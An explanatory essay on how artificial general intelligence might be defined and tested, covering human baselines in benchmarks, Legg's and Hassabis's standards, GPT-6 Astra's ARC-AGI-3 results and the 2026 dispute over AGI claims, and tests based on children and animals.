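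Changing the questions can change the human baseline even when the people stay the same. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of tasks meant to be easy for people, four people answered each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They got 80.3% right. The designers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. On the remaining 136 questions, people had got 90.8% right. A model that scored 85% on both sets would be above human level on the first and below it on the second. Some of the increase may be luck, because the designers used the same answers to choose the questions and to calculate the new score.

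Designers can also choose which people to include in the comparison. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests ten members of the public on each game but ranks only those who finish a level.

### Four human scores for the same questions

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They took 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and gave them to 20 AI models. They also recruited 100 people online, each of whom answered 240 of the questions under four sets of conditions. Participants saw the image either for only 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either both before and after seeing the image, or only after.

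| Time with the image | Question shown first? | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | No | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Yes | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse of the image and did not know what to look for, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the seven models that beat only the first group were above "human level" therefore depended on how the people were tested.

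The last row is the fairest comparison because it is closest to how people test the models, but people can do better than it shows. On V*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images, participants got only 60.6% right even in that condition, while the benchmark's published human score is 98.95%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the published one covers the whole benchmark in its original format. But that format offers more answers to choose from, which should have made it harder. Kang and colleagues' participants more likely scored lower because they could not zoom in. Six models beat them, including Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that few people would call superhuman.

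Readers usually can't check for such problems. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human score, another 28 gave one without saying how many people took part, and just one mentioned a time limit.

### Legg's typical person

Even a perfect sample of people wouldn't settle how high a system must rank within it. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A system could meet a lower bar while failing at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we consider people generally intelligent.

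Legg would test for this in two phases. First, the system attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know how well people typically do. Failing a single one disqualifies it. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or two looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system. This second phase is a good answer to the worry that a developer could build a narrow program for every task on a list, because the developer cannot know which tasks the team will think of.

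If the first phase is taken literally, though, people would fail it too. If the collection had 3,000 tasks and 99% of people could do each one, the average person would fail 30 of them. Some people cannot recognise faces, for example, and others get lost with a map. Legg also describes the goal more loosely, as a system that no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. That would allow a few scattered failures, as does Morris and colleagues' "very high percentage".

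Gary Marcus thinks Legg's bar is too low. In 2024, Legg wrote that AGI meant beating typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus replied that this was a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts, and that it differed from how the two had discussed the term in public the year before. But the definition does not seem to have been new. Legg had used almost the same words in a 2023 interview, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, where the bar was also the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do. Marcus may still be right that it is a low bar.

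In September 2026, Legg called it premature to say that anyone had reached AGI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The new institute, which Legg directs with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defines AGI in its launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Whether this is a higher bar than Legg's depends on which people's brains are the standard.

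### Hassabis and the year 1911

Hassabis measures AGI against an exceptional brain. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein derived in 1915.

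The obvious objection to this test is that almost nobody would pass it. A physicist in 1911 had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Thousands of trained people could have read all this, but only Einstein, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, developed it into general relativity, although David Hilbert came close to the final equations at about the same time. If general intelligence required passing this test, nearly everyone who has ever lived would lack it, including most winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Wang's rule that a definition of intelligence must apply to a normal person would exclude such a requirement.

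Hassabis may mean that passing this test is sufficient for AGI, not that it is required. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he says of a system that derived the theory, "If that is possible, that would be AGI". The earlier objection then no longer applies, but a system could be superb at theoretical physics and unable to plan a holiday. AI systems have already helped to prove new theorems, yet the institute's launch essay acknowledges that they still fail at some basic tasks. The developers would also know the right answer in advance, so they could keep adjusting the system until it produced that answer.

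The case for the high bar is stronger than these problems suggest. One argument for it is that a system trained on old texts cannot have read the answer, provided that nothing later leaks into its training data. Most tests don't separate reasoning from recall well, but a system that passed this one without such a leak would have gone well beyond what it was taught.

It also seems reasonable to compare a model with the whole range of human ability rather than with one person, because AI systems can be copied. A million copies of one model are much more alike than a million ordinary people, a few of whom will do something extraordinary. If the model can do only what is typical, its copies may never produce an Einstein. Legg makes the related point that building a machine that does typical things does not show that we know how to build one that invents new physics or writes a great symphony.

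Legg's solution is to keep both standards. He calls the higher one "full AGI" and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, expected it to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. This seems better than withholding the term AGI until a system can match Einstein. Einstein differed from a typical adult mostly in the depth of his physics, and a typical adult who could never have matched it can still hold a conversation, learn a job, plan a holiday and find her way around a new city.

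## ARC-AGI and the 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a test of intelligence should directly measure the ability to cope with something unfamiliar, which people use when they learn a job or find their way around a new city. In 2019 he proposed testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks, instead of how well it does practised ones, and published a set of puzzles for this. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on the third version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-3. Within days, two prominent executives had said that AGI was here, while the people who run the test declined to say so.

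### Efficient learning

Chollet argues that a high score on an ordinary test doesn't show that a program can learn other tasks. Developers can make a program good at chess, for example, by writing a lot of chess knowledge into it or letting it play millions of games. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", a definition that ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the ARC tests, still uses. This efficiency depends on what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how different the new task was from anything it had met. If two people learn a card game that is new to both, and one plays well after ten rounds while the other needs a hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure, at least at card games.

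In *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the third version, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". People are still the standard of comparison, but mainly for how fast they learn. A system does not have to know what educated adults know.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. This seems right, since a doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis from knowledge she already has is using her intelligence, even if she learns nothing new.

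The first ARC-AGI puzzles used small grids of coloured squares. The solver looked at a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. People took about 30 seconds on average. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC Prize released harder puzzles in March 2025, and AI systems later beat the human baseline on those too, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

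ARC Prize came to believe that some models had, accidentally or deliberately, trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched colours to the numbers that ARC-AGI files use for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering. This was one reason to replace the puzzles with something quite different.

### A game without instructions

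ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. The model's prompt says that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain what winning involves or what the controls do. The games rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can collide. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the rest private.

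In a game called ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the symbol doesn't match at first, so the player has to discover how to transform it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview version, in which later levels add energy that the player must refill, colours to match and a restricted view of the map. The only feedback is reaching the next level. Someone pressing keys at random would have a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level.

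For every level that an AI finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions, a, with the median number, h, among people who finished the same level:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes 10 actions where people took 10 scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores 1%. ARC Prize does not count reasoning or calls to software tools as actions, because they don't change anything in the game. An AI can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by taking fewer actions than people did, but the extra credit cannot make up for levels it fails to finish.

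Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 47%

The total score is the average over all games, so it does not give the share of games solved. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by playing very efficiently but getting stuck in some games.

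Counting actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. In a contest on the preview games, the winning program finished 18 levels but took 255,964 actions, and scored 12.58%. The programs built on language models finished far fewer levels. When the full test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading models.

### How well people do

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Members of the public finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

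Thirteen people played ls20. Six completed all seven levels, two completed five levels, and the other five people completed at most two. Because an unfinished level earns nothing, their average score could not have been above about 56%, however efficiently they played.

On the forum LessWrong, the user momom2 called the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result they wanted. The accusation goes too far, because leading models could make almost no progress in March 2026, and no reasonable way of scoring people would have closed that gap. But momom2 is right that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level. A score of 100% therefore means that a system matches typical successful players, who may be a minority.

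ARC Prize also asked the human players to stop after about 20 minutes on a game, and paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. Some who gave up would probably have succeeded with another hour.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 private games that it uses for commercial models, with two different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

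| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects Astra's score. At the "none" setting, where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, Astra scores 96.7%, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people. If so, Astra's 62.7% mostly reflects levels it never finished, perhaps because its notes lacked something it needed.

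An adult playing ls20 remembers her last move, why she made it, and which ideas she has already tried and rejected, all without taking notes. The standard harness is more like a game where the player forgets everything after each move and has only her own notes to go by. Nobody has published results for people playing this way, and they might do badly. The 99.9% score is therefore the fairer one for a comparison with an ordinary adult.

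The commentator 吴 (2026) objects in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") that 62.7% is closer to the ability of the model alone, while 99.9% measures a complete system optimised by engineers. This is true, but a person is also a complete system, and people take tests with their memory intact. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through such an interface.

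A special harness can raise a model's score by supplying a human strategy that works only for some games. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize therefore barred harnesses from its official leaderboard in March 2026. The Provider Adapter doesn't have this fault, since it uses OpenAI's general features for handling long conversations, not advice about the games. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

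Neither score measures memory from one day to the next. Someone who played ls20 on Monday would probably find a similar game easier on Tuesday, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says Astra's learning "dies with the run". A test of first attempts at unrelated games would not detect this difference.

### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level. Reports often describe this as a comparison with "the median person", which understates Astra's performance.

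This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra's notes show that it managed this by inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its planned moves. When the testers also let it write programs, it built tools for each game, such as one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted how patrols would move.

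Astra looks less efficient if one counts other resources. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for winning. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system knew before the test and how closely its earlier tasks resembled the test. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure either. Nobody has a good way to compare an adult's decades of experience with Astra's enormous amount of training. ARC Prize instead makes the private games unlike both the public ones and existing video games. This prevents a model from relying on memorised solutions, but a developer could still improve its score by training it on thousands of invented games in the same format.

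Other models scored about as high as Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so these scores probably also come from the more generous harness. In eight months, leading models had gone from scoring almost nothing to almost full marks.

### The September claims

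OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra to reporters on 3 September. His most quoted remark supplied the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he also spoke more cautiously, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. He went further in a separate interview quoted by AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

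Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, posting on 6 September that AGI had arrived and that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to say so. Huang clearly did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but this doesn't make him wrong.

A bigger problem for Huang's claim is that he had already made it by March, when Fortune published *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). At the time, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so he could not have based the earlier claim on Astra's results on that test. According to R&D World, he has also conceded that 100,000 AI agents would have no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

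Marcus mainly objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society likewise found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a pass mark. Without one, nobody can check the claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but Brockman did not show that Astra met that definition, and Astra's scores on tests of paid work were far from perfect.

Astra had just passed ARC Prize's test, and in OpenAI's announcement the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called it the best model ARC Prize had ever tested. But ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

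Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things it could not do.

Huxiu's article argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI has not arrived, because there would be nothing to argue about if it had. This doesn't follow, because much of the disagreement is about definitions, not about what Astra can do.

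### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus did have a more specific standard to offer. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that a system's intelligence was general. They said that four of the tasks were within reach of ordinary adults, two needed an expert, and four were at the limits of what the most capable people can do. In the order of their list, this gives:

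| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow and discuss a new film; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of reliable, bug-free code |
| Most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

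If the systems have not succeeded by the end of 2027, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If they have, Marcus donates $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. One system does not have to do everything, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task at a modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a rough guide. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on progress in hardware.

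A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two from the last row to pass. No ordinary adult could do that, and hardly anyone alive could. Even the first row is harder than it looks, because a later clarification asks for obituaries as good as those in The New York Times. The list would therefore be far too strict as a necessary condition for general intelligence. It makes more sense as a sufficient condition, which is how Marcus and Brundage use it, so failing it would not show that Astra lacked general intelligence.

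ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the task of learning new video games, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones and never require quick reactions. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then put the proof into a form that software could check. The last task requires this kind of work, but the bet, as later clarified, requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

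AGI Society points out that achievements spread across several systems are not achievements of Astra. This warning applies to Huang's statement, which was about one model, but less to the bet, which allows several systems to share the tasks.

### Which older tests Astra had taken

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Astra had many results from recent benchmarks. It had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. It had also taken several tests of computer use and professional work.

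There was much less evidence from the older tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The review also covered the coffee, robot student and employment tests. Astra has no body for the first two, and nobody appears to have run Nilsson's full employment test on it or published a score for it on the ten-ability battery.

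Astra had mostly taken tests that a developer can run quickly and often, and few of the tests designed specifically to recognise general intelligence. Some of the missing tests would be cheap to run. Jones and Bergen's version of the imitation game, for example, needed only a few hundred people and a website.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

The consulting firm Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, that is, of demanding something harder after a system has met the original standard. It says he helped to write "A Definition of AGI" but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which describe something closer to superintelligence.

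Marcus did not invent new conditions for Astra. He and Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024, almost a year before "A Definition of AGI" and 20 months before Astra. An article that Marcus (2022) co-wrote had already offered a bet with five conditions, at least three of which an AGI would have to meet. No one has shown that Astra met the standard that Forrester accuses him of abandoning.

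Forrester is right that the tasks ask for more than typical human intelligence. Marcus and Brundage say they drew on earlier proposals both for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans". Marcus has now published three standards, and someone with several can always point to whichever one the latest model fails. He could avoid the suspicion that he is doing this by saying which standard, once met, would lead him to accept that AGI had arrived. He has otherwise been fairly generous about Astra. In a passage quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it a genuine advance by several accounts and took its use of symbolic models as vindication of his long campaign for them.

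People can also loosen the definition of AGI. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is much easier to satisfy than the definition in OpenAI's charter. Forrester declared that AGI had arrived in a "competent" first stage, which it had described in 2025 as working within a specific domain under close supervision. That is an odd standard for *general* intelligence. Forrester itself said that Astra was only just over the threshold on two of its three criteria.

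ARC Prize's position is harder to judge. During the preview, it wrote of the gap between humans and AI on such games, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", which made closing the gap a necessary condition for AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that full marks would not prove a system was AGI. Declining to call Astra AGI was consistent with both statements. But when it released the human results, it announced that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human" and called the results the "receipt" showing it was not here yet. Readers could reasonably have taken this to mean that a system that closed the gap would be AGI.

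Defenders of harder tests often reply that a machine's success exposes a flaw in the old test, and sometimes they are right. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that beating the world chess champion required broad intelligence. Deep Blue showed that fast search and specialised knowledge were enough, and anyone could confirm this by giving it a task other than chess. Gemini's knowledge of the colour numbering was a sign of a problem with the early ARC-AGI puzzles. In both cases, there was evidence of a flaw apart from the machine's success.

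Nobody appears to have produced similar evidence against Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. The limits that ARC Prize mentions, fixed rules and definite goals, are a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of AGI, but they were visible in the test's design before any model took it.

A replacement should also be a test that ordinary people can pass. ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its successor. Both are worth measuring, but very few adults could do either. Requiring them for AGI would go far beyond ARC Prize's own definition, which is learning the skills people can learn as efficiently as people do. Games that continue over several weeks, with lessons from one helping in the next, would fit that definition better and test something that Astra's results leave open.

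Anyone who took scores below 1% in March as evidence that AI was far from general intelligence should take a score of 99.9% in September as evidence that it was closer, even if passing the test proves nothing by itself. ARC Prize revised its view to some extent, admitting that its prediction about efficiency had been wrong and calling Astra a "step-function change".

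## Whether ordinary adults, children and animals must pass

Most adults would fail several proposed criteria, including Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, the ten-ability battery and Hassabis's Einstein Test. Wang's rule that a definition of intelligence must apply to a normal person excludes all three as requirements, but people who prefer strict criteria have a reasonable answer. It is also unclear why the rule should cover only adults, since children and some animals learn and solve unfamiliar problems too.

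### Which human?

People are the only undisputed examples of general intelligence, and a necessary condition is one that every example meets. So a condition that most people fail isn't necessary. Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence at all, but if that's true, an artificial version would have nothing to match.

A criterion for general intelligence may still be reasonable if a few people with severe impairments, such as Henry Molaison's memory loss, fail it, but if nine adults in ten fail, it is measuring something other than general intelligence.

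Strict criteria often arise by accident, because "what a human can do" is ambiguous. In 2019, for example, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, defined AGI as AI that is "capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve". They clearly regard people as generally intelligent, but whether any person meets this definition depends on which humans it refers to. Here are invented scores out of ten for three people on four tasks, where 5 is acceptable:

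| | Follow a conversation | Plan a holiday | Prepare company accounts | Translate Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, an accountant | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Bill, a translator | 7 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Carol, a typical adult | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **To match one typical adult** | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **To do acceptably whatever anyone can do** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **To match the best person at each task** | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

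All three people match the typical adult. None of them meets either of the other standards, although the second requires only acceptable work. If the standards covered thousands of occupations and languages instead of four tasks, nobody would come close to meeting either of those two.

The second standard, that a machine can do whatever anyone can do, describes a society more than a person. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) use the phrase "community of knowledge" to describe how even simple parts of daily life depend on things other people know. A machine that met the standard would have most of that community's knowledge. It would be remarkable, but lacking such knowledge does not make Carol any less generally intelligent.

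The first standard has a weakness too, because it requires only what Carol happens to have learned. If she doesn't know the rules of chess, the machine need not be able to play. Yet Carol could learn them in an afternoon, and it would be strange to call a machine general if it couldn't. A better standard would give the typical adult a month to learn each task, like the training period in the job tests. This would add chess to the requirements, but probably not Finnish or company accounts.

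### Criteria that exclude most people on purpose

A definition that includes most people can seem useless. The world already has billions of ordinary adults, so a machine that only equals one of them doesn't sound important. Most people could not have made the scientific discoveries that changed how everyone lives. Someone who wants to predict when AI will transform the economy or become dangerous might therefore look for abilities that few people have.

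Predicting when AI will transform the economy is a legitimate purpose for a criterion, and such a criterion can exclude most people without being wrong, just as a medical licensing exam can. But it should then be judged by how well it predicts that change, and a very high human standard may predict it badly. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping only as well as an average bookkeeper, for a hundredth of the wage. Firms would start using it long before any machine matched the best expert at every task, so a criterion that required such a match would be met too late to be useful as a warning. The steam engine transformed the economy with no cognitive abilities at all. For this purpose, tracking costs and effects directly makes more sense, as researchers do when they speak of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

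Reserving the name AGI for systems that meet a high standard can also mislead people. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away may conclude that machines will match ordinary people in ten years, when the speaker meant the best expert in every field. Defenders of the high standard can point out that a low one misleads too. For years, people who warned about AGI were often thinking of systems far more powerful than a typical adult, so using the same word for a modest system could cause needless alarm or make the old warnings look silly. Legg's separate names for the two levels would avoid both kinds of confusion.

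### Turing's child machine

Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that engineers start by building a machine that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain would be easier to program because it was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The machine would not need legs or eyes. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a pupil can learn as long as they and their teacher can communicate somehow.

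This was a plan for building an intelligent machine, but it affects how to test one. If adult abilities come from a child's mind plus many years of education, a test of adult abilities measures the mind and the education together. A bright six-year-old would fail nearly every test of what educated adults know and can do, yet she has already learned a language and will learn most of what adults know if someone teaches her.

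The potential to learn cannot be enough, though. An untrained neural network can do nothing useful, but with enough data it may become a model that writes software. If potential were enough, the network would be generally intelligent before training. A standard based on children should therefore require a system to learn while testers watch, at roughly a child's pace.

In 2009 Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool" for observing AGI in its early stages. A robot or virtual character would play and learn in a copy of a preschool, with areas for activities such as building with blocks and pretend play. A preschool has the advantage of combining language, movement and social life while requiring very little prior knowledge. Goertzel and Bugaj meant it for *human-like* AGI, so they were not claiming that every general intelligence would do well there.

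### First words

Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, considers even the preschool impractical. It assumes that the machine can already use language, and it takes a lot of people's time in sessions that can't be repeated exactly. Park proposes testing whether a machine can learn its first words.

The proposal starts from three levels of learning. Earthworms, at the first level, act on instincts that only evolution changes. Rats and dogs, at the second, also learn from their own experience. At the third level, an animal learns from the experience of others. Many species do this by watching, but people can do it through language. Someone who has never seen cola can learn that it is worth drinking by being told that it is black, fizzy and tasty.

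Some communication only triggers behaviour the listener already has. If one dolphin could tell another that there was a shark over the reef, the second would stay away only because it already avoids sharks. But if the first could explain that it had eaten a fish with a shiny string attached and been hurt, the second might learn a new rule, to avoid such fish, without being hurt itself. Park defines human-level AI as an agent for which every possible experience has some description that would change the agent's behaviour in the same way as the experience itself.

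Nobody can check every possible experience, so the test is much narrower. An agent starts without any language, in an environment where someone can teach it, and passes if it learns part of a language without explicit rewards for doing so. Park's team was building a simulated nursery for this test, covering development up to 12 months. When the agent is thirsty, it cries, and a simulated mother brings a drink and says "Water!"

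Park argues by induction that an agent that can learn one description in this way can go on to learn all the others, but this doesn't follow. Many dogs learn what "walk" and "dinner" mean, but nobody has ever warned a dog about an unfamiliar danger by describing what happened to somebody else. Learning a few words may be a necessary step towards human language, but it is weak evidence that an agent can take the later steps.

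The test also cannot be given to a current language model, because the model already has language. In 2020 Park wrote that nobody knew how to program an agent that could learn a language. Models have since learned languages from text, without the mother or the thirst that the test simulates. Park might say that their words lack the necessary connection to senses and actions. But a current model that is told a certain command deletes files will usually avoid the command without trying it first, which is very close to what the definition requires. So a machine can apparently acquire the ability Park cares about without a simulated childhood.

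### The Tong test

The Tong test, named after the Chinese word for "general", also uses abilities that people develop when they are small. It places the system in a physical or simulated world with objects and other agents. According to a blog post, *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the system must:

- handle an unlimited variety of tasks
- have a system of values
- set tasks for itself
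- understand cause and effect
- have a real or virtual body.

For example, a system that cannot reach something on a high shelf should realise that it can push the thing off with a long stick and catch it. If someone asks it to clean a room, it should work out what needs doing. It should also know what to do with a $100 bill it finds on the floor, which a machine that simply removes small objects would throw away.

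These are good tests of understanding, and most adults would pass them. The demand for values is harder to defend. The test's designers divide values into two parts, an understanding of physical and social rules and the things the system itself cares about. Handling the banknote correctly requires only the first. A cleaner has to know that other people want to keep money, but she doesn't need any interest in money herself.

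Self-set tasks also fall into two kinds. Deciding to move the chairs before sweeping the floor is part of planning, which any general intelligence needs. Deciding, unasked, that the room ought to be clean requires a motive. If a machine could do whatever task someone gave it, including breaking the task into steps, it would be odd to say that it lacked intelligence because it had no motives of its own. It would lack initiative, and in that respect it would seem unlike a child, since children have many motives and rarely wait for instructions.

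The blog post treats the five features as signs of a "human-like sentient entity" and proposes adding a test of whether the system understands that others have thoughts and feelings. Understanding other people is useful for many tasks. Whether the system itself has feelings is a separate question, which a test of what it can do in a room cannot settle.

### What crows and dogs can do

Shevlin and colleagues argue that general intelligence already exists outside our species. They define it as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks, with learning and flexibility as its main features. By this standard, a crow that makes tools and remembers where it hid its food has some general intelligence, whereas AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, has none.

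The evidence on animals is fairly strong. Pothos and Widdows report that chimpanzees solve unfamiliar problems and improve a tool in several steps before using it, sometimes apparently with the finished form in mind. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects. Dogs respond to human gestures and can solve spatial puzzles. But Pothos and Widdows regard a pigeon's ability to find its way home from over 100 kilometres away as standard for the species, like walking in people, and not as a sign that the individual pigeon is clever.

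They conclude from such evidence that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals only in complex language. That is a large exception, since they also think that written language made science and technology possible. They also acknowledge that no animal does science and that animals seem to innovate only by gradual trial and error. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that flexible problem-solving comes in degrees and that some of it needs neither language nor an education.

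Shevlin and colleagues helped launch the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition to test machines for this kind of flexibility. A program explored a simulated playground and then had to find rewards in situations it had not practised. It might have to go around an obstacle, or remember that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In 2019 they judged that even the best AI fell far short of many animals. That claim is no longer safe for tasks on a screen, since Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games.

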